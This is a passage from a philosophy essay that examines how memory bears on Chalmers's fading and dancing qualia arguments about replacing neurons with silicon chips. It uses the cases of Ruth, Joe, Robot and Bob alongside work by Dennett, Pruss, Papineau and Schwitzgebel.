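In ordinary life too, phenomenal memory seems to fade while the memory record remains. In *Fading knowledge of qualia*, Pruss (2021) describes stubbing his toe. While it hurts, he knows what the pain feels like, but this knowledge fades until, after perhaps a few minutes, he has hardly any left. Similarly, Ruth may be sure next month that her ache was one of the worst she has had but have little idea how it felt.

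Pruss thinks this is a puzzle for everyone. A physicalist can't easily say what knowledge Pruss has lost, because he might still know every physical fact about the pain. He doesn't seem to have lost a concept either, since he can still think of "that experience" and tell whether a new pain is like it. Dualists have trouble too, because people usually forget by losing details or by finding a thing harder to call to mind, and Pruss seems to have done neither. He suggests that his knowledge may now represent the pain less well.

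A commenter on the post compared the process to a magnetic tape losing its peaks. Pruss answered that this doesn't explain why it is a loss of *knowledge*. But the commenter seems to have a point. People often recognise a face they couldn't have pictured a minute earlier, so Pruss's continued ability to recognise the pain doesn't show that everything he stored is intact.

This example differs from Joe's case, though someone who believes in fading qualia might like it because the words "it was agony" outlast the sense of what the agony was like. Pruss noticed his loss and wrote a blog post about it. If a friend asked Ruth next month, she would say she can't really remember how the ache felt. Unlike Joe's loss, hers affects what she says, so it is a change in function.

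### Concepts partly made of experience

When Ruth thinks "it felt like *that*", something must make her thought refer to an ache of that kind rather than a tickle. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, holds that when the thought is about a current experience, the experience itself determines what the thought refers to. His main example is Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has only ever seen black, white and grey. When she first sees something red, she attends to the quality of her experience and forms what Chalmers calls a direct phenomenal concept, which incorporates that quality. He compares the concept to something with a slot in it. Whatever quality fills the slot determines what the concept is about, so if the quality changes, the content changes with it immediately.

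Chalmers then adds Inverted Mary, who is physically and functionally just like Mary but sees green where Mary sees red. The two learn different things when they leave their black-and-white rooms, so they have different beliefs even though they function alike. Chalmers offers this as a conceivable case, though the laws of nature rule it out if organisational invariance is true.

A direct phenomenal concept lasts only as long as the experience, or a few moments longer if the subject keeps a vivid iconic memory of it (the very brief sensory memory that follows seeing something). By today Ruth has only what Chalmers calls a standing phenomenal concept. It is coarser, so she can think of a throb of roughly that sort but not of that exact throb. Chalmers doesn't try to settle what gives a standing concept its content, but he thinks it is probably some combination of a faint "idea" of the kind Hume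 described, dispositions to have such ideas, and dispositions to recognise the quality if it comes back.

Now suppose that surgeons replaced half of Ruth's neurons last night and that her experience has faded as a result. Her faint idea of the ache has presumably faded too, and so have the ideas she is disposed to have. She will still "recognise" a toothache tomorrow, but it will be a twinge, and she will greet it as the same awful ache. All the things that might fix the content of her concept have shifted in the same direction. So on this view her phenomenal memory changes although her memory record doesn't. The result depends on when the surgeons operated:

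| Surgery | Yesterday's ache | What Ruth says today | Her phenomenal memory today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Severe | "It was agony" | Of a severe ache, which is right |
| Last night | Severe | "It was agony" | Of a milder ache, which is wrong |
| Last week | A twinge | "It was agony" | Of a mild ache, which is roughly right |

The strangest case is in the last row, where Ruth has a fairly accurate phenomenal memory of a twinge, but the memory doesn't influence anything she says. Chalmers could add this case to his reasons for thinking that experience wouldn't fade.

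On the same account, Joe is slightly less mistaken than he seemed. Chalmers argues that a direct phenomenal belief can't be false, because the concept takes its content from the quality that the belief applies it to. If Joe attends to his pink experience and thinks "it is like *this*", he is right. He is mistaken when he applies an older, standing concept and thinks "this is bright red", but Chalmers says that anyone can be mistaken in beliefs of that kind. Joe is still badly off, because he can't put these true beliefs into words and they never affect his judgements in the functional sense.

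Papineau, a materialist about consciousness, also used to hold that the experience is an essential part of the concept. He compared such concepts to quotation marks, which refer to a word by displaying it. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, he gives up this comparison. He now thinks that perception leaves stored sensory templates, which people use to collect information. Someone who sees a bird can use the template to think about the bird's species and store the fact that it eats seeds. She can also use it to think about her experience of seeing the bird and store the fact that the experience stops when she shuts her eyes. The second kind of thought still involves a version of the experience, either current or imagined, but it refers to the experience because of the template's function, not because of how the experience feels.

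Papineau accepts the surprising consequence that a state with no feel at all could refer to the same experience if it did the same job. He thinks people already have something similar. Ruth can think, truly, "I am not having or imagining that pain now". This thought couldn't be true if thinking about the pain always required having a version of it. Papineau says the person in such cases uses a "phenomenally derived" concept, which keeps the information in a non-sensory file. He mainly discusses perceptual experiences but thinks pains are similar enough for a parallel account.

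The two views differ about Ruth after last night's surgery. If Papineau is right, her thoughts about yesterday's ache are still about an ache of that severe kind, although recalling it now feels fainter. If Chalmers is right, what the thoughts are about may have changed too. Chalmers's view is most persuasive for an experience that someone is having now, since it is hard to imagine Mary's new concept varying independently of what she sees. He says such independent variation is easier to imagine with standing concepts, which are the kind we use in remembering. The claim that Joe's memories would change in content is therefore much more speculative than the claim about his current beliefs.

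### Whether Robot remembers the toothache

Suppose the surgeons replace all of Ruth's neurons and the resulting system, Robot, feels nothing. Robot still says of the toothache, "it was agony". Whether it remembers the toothache depends on what remembering requires.

In 1966, C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave the most influential account of remembering. As Michaelian and Robins explain it in *Beyond the causal theory?*, a person remembers an event if they experienced it, they now represent it, and the experience caused the representation in the right way. Michaelian and Robins illustrate this with Roger, who goes to a magic show and later loses his memory in an accident. If he makes up a story that happens to match the show, he isn't remembering, because nothing connects the story to what he saw. If he described the show to his friend Lane before the accident and Lane now tells him about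 it, there is a causal connection, but Roger is relearning about the show, not remembering it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the connection to run through a memory trace, a state that the experience left in the person and that carries its content.

It doesn't matter much what the trace is made of. Plato compared it to marks in wax, and Martin and Deutscher to the grooves of a record. Michaelian and Robins say the theory requires traces to be distinct states with distinct contents, but otherwise leaves the physical details open. A set of chips could presumably meet this requirement.

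Copying a neuron's state into a chip seems different from what Lane did for Roger. Roger had lost his memory, and Lane filled the gap. Ruth never has such a gap, because nearly all of the trace is in place at every step, and each chip takes over its neuron's share before the next neuron is removed. This seems closer to copying a record in stages than to hearing again from someone else what happened.

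Robot may fail the condition that the person must have experienced the event. If the surgeons operated last night, Ruth experienced yesterday's toothache, and Robot may remember it, provided that Robot is Ruth. If they finished last week, there was an inflamed nerve and a lot of complaining yesterday, but nobody felt an ache, so Robot couldn't remember what it was like. Robot could still remember the afternoon in a thin sense, for example what time the clock showed when the dentist rang.

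Some causal theories require more at the time of recall. Cheng and Werning's theory, as Michaelian and Robins describe it, includes a role for autonoesis, which is consciousness of oneself in subjective time. If autonoesis has to be phenomenal consciousness, a Robot without experience has no episodic memories, regardless of when the surgery took place.

Someone may doubt that Robot is the same person as Ruth. Shoemaker's notion of quasi-memory is meant for such cases. Quasi-memory is like memory, except that the past experience may have been someone else's. Lee, in *q-Memory (Parfit)*, gives Derek Parfit's definition: I quasi-remember an experience if I have a belief about it that seems like a memory, someone had the experience, and my belief depends on it in the way a memory would. Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, points out that if I quasi-remember doing something, I can infer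 that somebody did it but not that I did. Morgan thinks the idea of a memory-like relation to another person's past is a mistake.

If the notion of quasi-memory does make sense, and a belief can seem like a memory to something that feels nothing, then Robot quasi-remembers Ruth's toothache in the case where the surgery was last night, whether or not Robot is Ruth. If the surgery was last week, nobody had the toothache, so Robot doesn't quasi-remember it and would be wrong to infer even that somebody had it.

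In his 2007 post, Pruss argues that knowing what a pain is like doesn't require anyone to have had it. He imagines a neuroscientist who has never felt pain and who implants another woman's memories of painful accidents in her own brain. Recalling these accidents presumably seems the same to her as it does to the other woman, so if one of them knows what pain is like, both do. She may not even need the other woman's memories, since she could work out what state her own brain would be in several years after a fall from a bicycle and implant that. Pruss admits that one could reply that genuine memories feel different from false ones, but he doesn't find that very plausible. If he is right, Robot's history isn't what stops it from knowing what a toothache is like. Robot still differs from the neuroscientist in that she is conscious when she consults her implanted memories and Robot, by assumption,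 isn't conscious.

*Representing the past* calls the causal theory the default view in contemporary philosophy but says that debates persist over what memory traces must be like. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, reports critics' objection that several experiences can shape a single trace. Toothaches Ruth had years ago, for example, may have helped shape her record of yesterday. This makes it harder to say which experience a trace comes from, but the difficulty is the same whether the trace is stored in neurons or in silicon.

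### Chalmers's argument from memory

The causal theory also creates a difficulty for Chalmers. In the 1996 book, he accepts that physical causes are enough to explain behaviour and argues that experience is not itself physical. This suggests that experience has no effect on what people do or on what their brains store. If so, yesterday's ache, as distinct from the neural activity that went with it, did nothing to produce Ruth's memory of it. If remembering something requires a causal connection to it, Ruth doesn't remember her ache, and Chalmers doesn't remember the tangy smell of mothballs in a closet from his childhood, which is one of his examples.

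Chalmers calls this the argument from memory. He replies that the causal theory "is not written in stone" and that a different causal connection is enough. Yesterday Ruth believed that she was in pain. On his view, the pain justified this belief because she was directly acquainted with it, and the belief caused her belief today that she was in pain yesterday. If someone insists that the word "remember" requires a causal connection to the experience itself, he is happy to say that we "pseudo-remember" our experiences. He thinks nothing important would be lost, as long as some mechanism gives people true beliefs about their past experiences.

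Suppose a deaf man remembers a flash of lightning. He knows that thunder goes with lightning, so he can infer that there was thunder, but he doesn't remember any. So a causal connection to something that reliably accompanies an event isn't enough for remembering the event. Chalmers can answer that Ruth was acquainted with her ache, whereas the man was never acquainted with the thunder. That difference is real, but Ruth's acquaintance with the ache left no trace of its own. If her brain had worked the same way without any ache, it would have stored the same record. On this answer, whether her belief today is a memory or a mistake depends on whether she had the ache yesterday, even though the ache made no difference to the record.

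Chalmers's zombie twin, a physical duplicate without experience, would share his beliefs in the functional sense. Chalmers says he can still know that he is having an experience now, because his evidence is the experience itself, which the twin lacks. This is plausible for Ruth while her tooth is hurting. By the next day the ache has gone, and she has only a belief that it hurt and perhaps a faint recollection, neither of which is the ache. To trust them, she has to assume that brain states like the one she was in yesterday come with pain.

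Both sides of the debate about fading accept this assumption for people with ordinary brains, so Chalmers's reply deals with the objection it was meant for. But if the surgeons operated last week, the assumption is what the two sides dispute. Ruth's memory can't support it, because she would have the same record whether the ache was severe or only a twinge.

His later suggestion about Hume's "ideas" has the same problem. Hume thought that an idea resembles an earlier impression because it derives from that impression. If experiences cause nothing, Ruth's faint idea of the ache doesn't derive from the ache. Instead, yesterday's brain state caused today's, and the laws of nature link the first to an ache and the second to a matching idea. If those laws were different for silicon, last night's surgery could leave Ruth without a matching idea even though the causal chain was intact.

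A physicalist who thinks the ache just was a state of Ruth's brain can say that it caused her memory in the ordinary way. This doesn't settle Robot's case, since a physicalist may also think that only neurons can be in that state.

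## What noticing a fade would require of memory

People often retell the fading qualia argument in a form that depends on memory in a way that Chalmers's published version doesn't. In this version, you have surgery that replaces your neurons with chips. If your experience were fading during the surgery, you would notice. But you wouldn't notice anything, because the chips do what the neurons did, so your experience isn't fading.

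### A row of systems and a single patient

Chalmers's series consists of different systems, not one patient at different stages. They could all be sitting in a row at the basketball game, with the spectator at one end, Robot at the other and Joe in the middle. Joe need never have been the spectator. A factory could have finished him this morning, half neurons and half chips, in exactly the state her brain is in now. He would have her memory record, including a childhood he never had. He would never have seen bright red, so nothing would have faded for him. Yet he would still judge that the shirts appear bright red when they appear pink to him. He could make this mistake about his current experience even if he had existed for only an hour.

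Chalmers mentions that the systems in a fading series can have different histories, but says this isn't true of his other thought experiment, where a switch changes one person's experience while she watches.

The claim that you would notice a fade is about one person at two times. Suppose the surgeons operate on the spectator during the game, so that the shirts look bright red to her in the first quarter and pink in the fourth. If the claim is right, she should be able to tell the difference, and for that she needs some access in the fourth quarter to how the shirts looked in the first.

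In ordinary life too, one of these failures can occur without the other. Someone whose white kitchen has yellowed over ten years may hold a paint card against the wall, pick out the right shade of cream, and have no idea that the wall has changed. She has missed a change, but she isn't wrong about how the wall looks to her today. Joe from the factory, who has had no change to miss, is wrong about how things look to him today.

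Chalmers's case against fading rests on a claim about introspection of present experience. Only his argument about the switch relies on the principle that people can notice significant changes in their experience. So an objection that explains why people miss changes may be correct without making Joe any less puzzling.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, numbers the systems from Entity 0, who is Chalmers, to Entity N, who is Robot, and discusses what an entity in between says about its current experience. He imagines that one part of the brain introspects by querying the others. If the visual area is silicon and has no red experience, it still sends back the signal it would have sent if it had one, so the introspecting part gets the wrong answer. He calls this a cartoon of how introspection works. It doesn't involve memory, and if it is roughly right,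 it explains both kinds of failure.

Schwitzgebel also describes seeing a particular shade of maroon and then, after a blink, a slightly different one. He might well miss the difference because his memory for colours is too coarse. The example concerns only his judgment about change, since he could still be right about each shade as he sees it.

*Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, a self-posted draft by Aides, raises two further objections. In the first, someone cuts the rope holding up a vase one fibre at a time until it gives way and the vase smashes. This is meant to show that small steps can bring about a sudden loss, so it concerns abrupt disappearance and doesn't address whether someone would notice a fade. The second suggests that if brains are partly random, a neural circuit and its silicon copy will diverge, and switching between them might produce a pattern that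 the rest of the brain could detect. That could help someone notice the switching, but it wouldn't help Joe, because he isn't switching between circuits.

### Noticing as a comparison

Here is a simple model of what the spectator does when she checks whether the colours have changed. In the first quarter she judges how vivid the shirts look, on a scale from 0 to 1, and her brain stores the result. In the fourth quarter she judges again and compares the new judgement with the stored one. If they differ by more than some threshold, say 0.1, she concludes that something has changed. (All the numbers in this section are illustrative. Nobody has measured vividness on such a scale.)

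With an untouched brain, she judges 1.0 in the first quarter. By the fourth, the record has fallen to 0.95 and her new judgement is 1.0. The difference is 0.05, so she thinks nothing has changed.

Suppose the surgeons replace half her neurons at half-time. The record is still 0.95, because the chips preserve it, and her new judgement is still 1.0, because the chips produce the judgement that the neurons would have produced. The difference is 0.05 again. The calculation doesn't include how vivid the shirts actually look to her in the fourth quarter, so she would reach the same verdict whether that vividness was 1.0 or 0.5.

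A better memory wouldn't help her notice the fade, because even a perfect record of her earlier judgments would match her later ones. If she wrote "shirts: 1.0" in a notebook in the first quarter, then in the fourth she would read the entry, look up and write "1.0" underneath it. Paying closer attention wouldn't help either, since the chips would also do whatever her neurons would have done in that case.

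The comparison still works. If someone dims the lights in the arena, her judgement falls to 0.6 and she correctly says that it has got darker. She can detect any change that alters the signals reaching her judgement, but the fade, by stipulation, doesn't alter them.

The isomorph might even say that the colours have faded and be right by luck. Suppose an ordinary spectator gets bored and starts to think, wrongly, that the shirts looked brighter earlier. Her half-silicon isomorph thinks so too, and if the isomorph's experience has faded, the thought is true. But the isomorph would have thought this even if the surgery had dulled nothing. She hasn't noticed the fading, because noticing a change requires a judgement that depends on the change.

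The slowness of the fade does not explain her failure to notice it, because in the example the surgeons replaced half her brain at half-time and she still did not notice. Slowness can hide a change. Many people have missed slow changes in their own eyesight, and if vividness fell from 1.0 to 0.5 in a hundred steps of 0.005, each step would be far below the threshold. But Chalmers needs the small steps to get from the spectator to Joe, not to explain why nobody notices.

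So far, noticing has meant a kind of processing. Mogensen makes this explicit: Joe can't notice anything amiss if noticing requires cognitive processing of a kind that the brain's fine-grained organisation determines. Searle objected that "noticing" could also mean something conscious. Someone who agrees might hope that the spectator could at least *feel* a contrast between how the shirts look now and how she recalls them looking earlier.

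### When seeing and remembering fade together

Suppose that before the surgery, seeing the shirts has a vividness of 1.0 and recalling them has a vividness of 0.3. The spectator is used to recollections being fainter than the original experiences, so a faint recollection doesn't make her think the shirts looked faint. In effect, she divides the recollection's vividness by 0.3 to get the original's. The result is 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1.0, which matches how vivid the shirts look when she opens her eyes.

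Now the surgery halves both, so seeing drops to 0.5 and recalling to 0.15. When she scales up as before, she gets 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.5, which again matches how the shirts look. The ratio of seeing to recalling is still 10 to 3, so even if she could directly compare how the two experiences feel, she would find no sign of a fade.

The difference between them has fallen from 0.7 to 0.35. But to notice this, she would have to compare today's difference with the one in the first quarter, which she can only recall, and the difference she recalls has presumably shrunk as well.

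The result is different if only one of the two fades:

| What the surgery halves | Seeing | Recalling | Original that the recollection stands for | Felt comparison | What she says |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | The same | "No change" |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | The same | "No change" |
| Seeing only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Half as vivid as before | "No change" |
| Recalling only | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | Twice as vivid as before | "No change" |

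The idea that memories might be stored relative to a standard that can shift comes from Dennett's *Quining Qualia* (1988), where he argues that there are no qualia as philosophers have traditionally understood them. He considers the familiar surprise of returning to a childhood classroom and finding the desks tiny. Suppose a child was 120 cm tall and her desk was 60 cm high, so she stored its height as half her own. Thirty years later she is 180 cm tall, so "half my height" now means 90 cm, and the 60 cm desk looks too small. She can tell something is off because her standard has grown and the desk hasn't. If seeing and recalling faded together, the standard and the thing she measures by it would shrink at the same rate, so there would be no such surprise.

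If only seeing fades, the spectator can still picture fairly well how the shirts looked in the first quarter, but the shirts in front of her now look half as vivid as they did then. If anything could make her notice the fade, this difference should. Yet she still judges that nothing has changed, because her judgement depends on the signals, which are the same as before. If seeing dropped to 0.2, looking at the shirts would give her a fainter experience than picturing them with her eyes shut, and she would still say that they looked as bright as ever.

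Calling this a *felt* mismatch could mislead, because having two experiences that differ isn't the same as experiencing the difference. Normally, when a contrast strikes a person, something in her brain registers it. If this one struck the spectator, she would be in a new mental state that nothing in her processing reflected. Her case would then start to resemble that of Searle's trapped patient and raise the same problems. Someone who believes in the fade should say only that the two experiences differ and that the spectator doesn't notice the difference.

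Even this is awkward for the objector. Misjudging a change with both the present experience and the memory in mind is stranger than overlooking it because there is nothing left to compare the present with. The objector's position is therefore easier to defend if seeing and recalling fade together, which depends partly on where in the brain the surgeons begin.

### Which neurons go first

In Chalmers's version of the surgery, the silicon spreads outward in patches. Mogensen points out that it is also natural to imagine the surgeons replacing neurons at random, and that the argument should hold either way. The order of replacement doesn't affect what the spectator says, but it could greatly affect what happens to her memory of experience.

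Suppose, for simplicity, that the vividness of an experience depends on the share of neurons left in the brain area responsible for it. (This would be false if conscious brain activity exists only as a whole or not at all.) Suppose also that recalling a colour reuses the areas that were active in seeing it. Memory circuits elsewhere in the brain would then, roughly, identify which visual activity to reactivate, and the visual areas would produce the faint image.

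The objector's best case is the one where the surgeons start with the visual areas, because seeing and recalling rely on the same cells there and so fade together. If the surgeons start with the memory circuits, nothing fades at first. The silicon circuits trigger the same activity in visual areas that are still made of neurons, so the spectator pictures the first quarter as vividly as ever. During this time, her memory is largely silicon, and she makes no mistakes about how the shirts look or how she recalls them looking.

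If recall instead has its own areas, separate from those for seeing, the patches produce the lopsided cases in the table. Starting with the visual areas dulls only seeing, while starting with the recall areas dulls only recall. In the second case, she is right about the shirts in front of her but wrong when she says she can picture the first quarter as clearly as ever. This too is an error about the present, because picturing something is an experience she is having now.

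Random replacement removes these differences. If each neuron in the brain has a 50% chance of having been replaced, the expected number replaced in an area of a million neurons is 500,000, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500. The share replaced will almost certainly be between 49.8% and 50.2%, and the same is true of any other area of that size. On our simple assumption, seeing and recalling therefore fade at the same rate, whether or not they use the same cells.

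An objector can't consider only the random order. If an unconscious Robot is possible under the laws of nature, then any order that preserves function could lead to it, and some of these orders have results that memory doesn't make any easier to accept.

Mogensen considers the case in which the surgeons replace all the neurons that encode visual information and no others. One might expect Joe to hear the crowd, smell the food and feel his headache as the spectator does, but to see nothing, while still describing the bright red shirts. Mogensen thinks that this would be a bizarre failure of introspection, and he avoids it by denying that Joe would lose his visual experience and keep the rest. Someone who accepts that Joe would can't explain the failure by saying that his memories have faded too, because Joe doesn't have to remember the first quarter to discover that he is hearing a great deal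 and seeing nothing. Both are facts about his present experience, and his hearing hasn't faded.

The surgeons could also begin with whatever parts do the comparing. Schwitzgebel considers something similar for the switch case, where the part that introspects has a silicon backup. He suggests that the person's experience might then differ while she lacked the concepts or memory mechanisms to notice or remember the difference. In the fading case, the spectator's visual areas and memory circuits would be intact, and only the parts that assess them would be silicon. Perhaps her sense of having compared the two would grow faint, but the shirts would still look bright red and she would be right to say so. She is most clearly mistaken when the surgeons replace the areas she makes judgements about.

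### Chase, Sanborn and the coffee

Dennett tries to undermine the idea that we could say, in principle, whether a person's experience has changed or only her memory of it. He tells a story about two coffee tasters, Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn, whose job is to keep the taste of Maxwell House coffee constant. After about six years, neither likes it any more. Chase says that the coffee tastes as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says that his standards haven't changed, but the coffee tastes different to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or another part of his perceptual machinery. He can't detect any change from one day to the next.

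Both men rely on their memory of how the coffee tasted six years ago. Chase may be wrong because the taste drifted so slowly that his memory of it drifted too. Sanborn may be wrong because his standards have risen and he now remembers the old coffee as better than it was. Each may also be partly right.

Suppose that how much Chase likes a coffee is its taste score minus the standard he holds it to. Six years ago the taste was 8 and the standard was 5, so he liked it by 3. Now he dislikes it by 1. The taste may still be 8 and the standard may have risen to 9, or the standard may still be 5 and the taste may have fallen to 4. Both may also have changed, with the taste now 6 and the standard 7. Chase knows the result of the subtraction, and Dennett thinks this is all he can know just by reflecting.

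Tests could help us assess the two men's accounts. If Chase can't recognise a coffee he sipped a few minutes earlier, we shouldn't put much trust in his claim about six years ago. Damage early in the pathway from Sanborn's tongue would support his story. But Dennett argues that such tests only distinguish the extremes, because everything the men do or say results from both how the coffee tastes to them and how they react to the taste.

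Chase and Sanborn at least know that something has changed, because they have stopped liking the coffee. The spectator's case is worse in this respect, because her result hasn't changed and so no test of her behaviour could reveal that anything has.

In another of Dennett's cases, surgeons rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty. He gradually adapts, until he again calls sugar sweet and passes every test he passed before the operation. Physiologists discover that the adaptation took place in the process by which his brain compares present tastes with remembered ones. Two explanations fit this finding. On the first, sugar still tastes salty to him, but his memories have changed so that he remembers sugar tasting salty. On the second, the comparison comes before the experience, and sugar tastes sweet to him again. Dennett argues that the physiological facts are the same on both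 explanations. Chase can't settle the question either, because he would be equally sure in both cases that sugar tasted the way it used to.

Dennett compares memory to a cable that feeds one person's visual experience into another person's brain. If the second person reports a yellow sky, a technician can turn the plug over, and then she reports a blue one. The only way to decide which orientation is correct is to see which one makes the two people's reports agree, and that assumes what the cable was supposed to test. According to Dennett, a person who consults her memory to check whether her experience has changed faces the same problem, with her past self in place of the other person.

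Dennett sees no good reason to insist that the question about Chase has an answer. People who wear spectacles that turn everything upside down adapt within days. Dennett thinks it would be naive to suppose that they must either have turned their visual field the right way up again or have turned the rest of their mind upside down to match it. A course discussion on a University of Southampton site, *Re: Orwellian and Stalinesque Revision*, applies the same reasoning to a much shorter interval. Someone reports having seen a spotted cat. Either she first saw it without spots and a later experience wiped out the memory (the "Orwellian" story), or she saw spots from the start (the "Stalinesque" one). The discussion presents Dennett as inferring that there is no fact about which happened, since neither she nor anyone else can find out.

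That inference is weak as it stands. Nobody can find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died, but there was surely some number. Dennett's better argument is that Chase's question may be unclear. When Chase tells his wife that he no longer likes the taste, she replies that the dislike changes the experience. He had never decided whether "that taste" included his reaction to it, so there may be no answer to whether it is still the same, just as there may be no answer to whether a much-repaired house is still the same house.

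This works quite well for coffee. It is less convincing for red and pink, or for a throbbing head and a twinge, where the supposed change involves more than what the person likes.

An objector to Chalmers can borrow Dennett's claim that nobody, including the patient, can tell a change in experience from a compensating change in memory. But she can't also accept that there is no fact of the matter about which one changed, because then there would be no fact that Joe's experience has faded, and that is the possibility she is defending. She has to hold that the fade would be real even though no comparison could detect it.

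Unlike Chase's physiologists, she can draw on the surgeons' exact knowledge of which cells they have replaced. If experience requires neurons and the silicon is all in the visual areas, she can say that seeing has faded and memory hasn't. But this relies on her theory that neurons matter, so it can't be evidence for the theory. She also needs to know which areas experience depends on, and whether they come before or after the comparison with memory. Dennett says physiology leaves that question open.

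### Gaps that nobody notices

A person can also lack experience for a while without being aware of it. If the spectator dozes off for ten minutes, she usually works it out afterwards. The score was 40–38 and now it is 52–49, and she can't recall any of the baskets in between. Her memory has a gap with an edge on either side. Dennett (1993), discussing the eye's blind spot in *Living on the Edge*, remarks that nobody can perceive an edge without representing both sides of it. After sleeping, the spectator can reconstruct the far side from the scoreboard.

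Now suppose that chips remove all her experience for ten minutes while her brain keeps functioning as usual. She cheers the baskets, her brain records them, and then her experience comes back. Her memory has no gap for her to notice, because she has a detailed record of the ten minutes she didn't experience. When she later says "I saw that shot go in", she is conscious and rational but wrong about her own past experience.

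Memory fully explains this mistake, because she is relying on a record that is just what it would have been if she had been conscious. Nobody would expect her to do better. During the ten minutes, there was no conscious subject to be mistaken. So the case seems to involve no failure of the kind Chalmers finds incredible, though he would still object to experience switching on and off with the chips.

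Much shorter gaps may be normal if experience comes in discrete frames, a view for which Mogensen cites work by VanRullen and by Herzog and colleagues. If there were ten frames a second, each followed by a 20-millisecond gap, the spectator would have no experience for a fifth of the time, or eight minutes of a forty-minute game, but she would still describe the game as continuous.

This suggests that experience might fade in another way, with each frame staying fully vivid but the gaps getting longer as the chips go in. Halfway along the series, Joe sees bright red for half of every second and nothing for the other half. Whenever he is conscious and judges that the shirts look bright red, he is right. He is wrong only about how continuous his experience is, and he would have to remember the gaps to get that right, so memory accounts for nearly all of his mistake.

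This possibility is ingenious but has little support. The evidence about frames doesn't suggest that changing the brain's material would lengthen the gaps while its activity kept exactly the same rhythm. And at the far end of the series, some system would have a single vivid frame left. That frame would have to either vanish in one step, which would be abrupt loss on a small scale, or shrink until it was too brief to contain anything like a view of a basketball game. Although gaps are a good model for the complete absence of experience, they fit Joe poorly, because Chalmers describes him as conscious throughout and seeing pink.

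### What "bright" is measured against

Memory might help with Joe's error about the present in one way. Calling an experience bright places it on a scale, which people presumably get from their past experiences. If Joe's whole range of experience has shrunk by half, and "bright" means something like "near the top of my range", then shirts that look 0.5 vivid to him do look bright, and he would be using the word correctly. His recollections have faded too, so nothing he recalls is any brighter.

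Dennett answers moves of this kind with an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone says "But I know how tall I am!" and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. He can't be wrong, because he has hardly said anything. Similarly, if "bright" means only "as bright as things get for me", Joe's claim is safe only because it has almost no content. When the spectator complains about her head, she seems to mean that it hurts a lot, not that the pain ranks high among her headaches. A child who has only had mild headaches may describe the worst of them as agony, and adults will think she is exaggerating.

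Comparisons within a single moment don't depend on a remembered scale. The spectator sees a scarlet shirt next to a crimson one and judges that they look different. Joe makes the same judgement, and he is wrong if, as Chalmers supposes, such differences have to disappear before experience does.

But differences can get smaller without disappearing. If scarlet and crimson are 4 units apart in the spectator's experience, they might be 2 units apart in Joe's and 1 unit apart in the experience of a system further along. Each would be right that the shirts look different, and the difference would shrink gradually, reaching zero only when experience was gone. Chalmers can't easily rule this out, since he allows elsewhere in the paper that neighbouring shades of dark red may differ by too little for anyone to tell them apart. He could reply that a difference that makes no impression on the subject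 isn't a difference in how things look to the subject. But the difference does make a functional impression on Joe, because he sorts the shirts correctly.

Joe would be least mistaken if his experiences faded evenly in this way. He would be right about which shirts look alike, which noise is louder and whether his head hurts more than his feet. He would be wrong only about how intense his experiences were. Those mistakes would still be large, since a system near the end of the series would judge that its head was throbbing when it had almost no pain. The fade would also be uneven if the surgeons started with vision and left hearing for later.

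Dennett reports that people often reply that, whatever else they may be wrong about, they know how it is with them right now. He asks what follows from this knowledge if Chase can't use it to tell whether the coffee or his standards have changed. Chase may indeed learn nothing from it about how things were six years ago. But someone who knows how it is with her now should know whether she is in severe pain, and Joe gets this wrong. The objector can use memory to explain why a patient would wake up after the surgery and find everything just as it was. She needs an account of introspection to explain how Joe can have a twinge and sincerely judge it to be a throbbing headache.

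## Switching between neurons and silicon while the subject watches

Chalmers's second thought experiment, the dancing qualia argument, is about one person who watches for a change in his own experience and misses it. Chalmers needs it because the fading argument doesn't address inversion. Joe is a problem for opponents because he says his experience is rich when it isn't. But suppose the silicon isomorph at the far end of the series has experiences as vivid as anyone's and sees blue where the spectator sees red. The systems in between might see various purples. They would draw all the right distinctions and have intense experiences whenever they said they did, so none of them would be badly wrong about its own experience.

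### Ten steps from red to blue

In *Let's Dance!*, a critique of the argument, Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) call the subject Bob. Bob is looking at a red apple. His all-silicon isomorph is looking at an apple just like it and, by assumption, sees blue. Chalmers considers the intermediate systems, with 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of the brain replaced. Including Bob and the isomorph, there are eleven systems, with ten steps between them. Chalmers claims that at least one step must be noticeable, meaning that a person who had the experiences on both sides of it could tell them apart.

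For example, suppose red and blue are 100 units apart on a scale of how different colours look, and people can tell two colours apart if they differ by at least 5 units. If ten steps lead from red to blue, at least one must cover 10 units or more, because ten smaller steps would total less than 100. People could therefore tell apart the colours before and after that step. A detour through green would only increase the distance the steps must cover.

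The argument can't exclude a very mild inversion between colours that are close together. Chalmers allows that there may be nine shades between dark red and a slightly darker red, each indistinguishable from the next. He thinks it would be odd, though, for the world to permit small inversions but not large ones.

Chalmers limits each step to about a tenth of the brain because, if surgeons replaced half of it, someone could object that they had created a new person, who wouldn't be expected to notice a change. He thinks replacing 20% or 25% might still avoid this objection. If colour experience depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, surgeons could invert it completely in one step while replacing very little of the brain.

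### The switch

The surgeons now build the silicon circuit that distinguishes two such neighbours and install it in Bob's head, next to the neural circuit that does the same job. Both circuits receive the same signals, so their states stay synchronized, but a switch lets only one at a time affect the rest of the brain. Before anyone flips the switch, the silicon circuit plays no part in Bob's processing. Afterwards, Bob is the same as the neighbouring system except for an idle bundle of neurons. Chalmers supposes for simplicity that this neighbour sees blue, so Bob now sees blue too.

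Suppose someone has asked Bob to stare at the apple and shout if it changes colour. He doesn't shout, because his brain is doing exactly what it would have done if nobody had touched the switch. Even if the surgeons flip it back and forth, so that his experience alternates between red and blue, he will go on saying that he sees a red apple. Chalmers (1995) gives a shorter version in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* and argues that such unnoticed changes would violate the principle that we can notice significant changes in our experiences whenever we are paying attention. He concludes that Bob's experience doesn't change at all.

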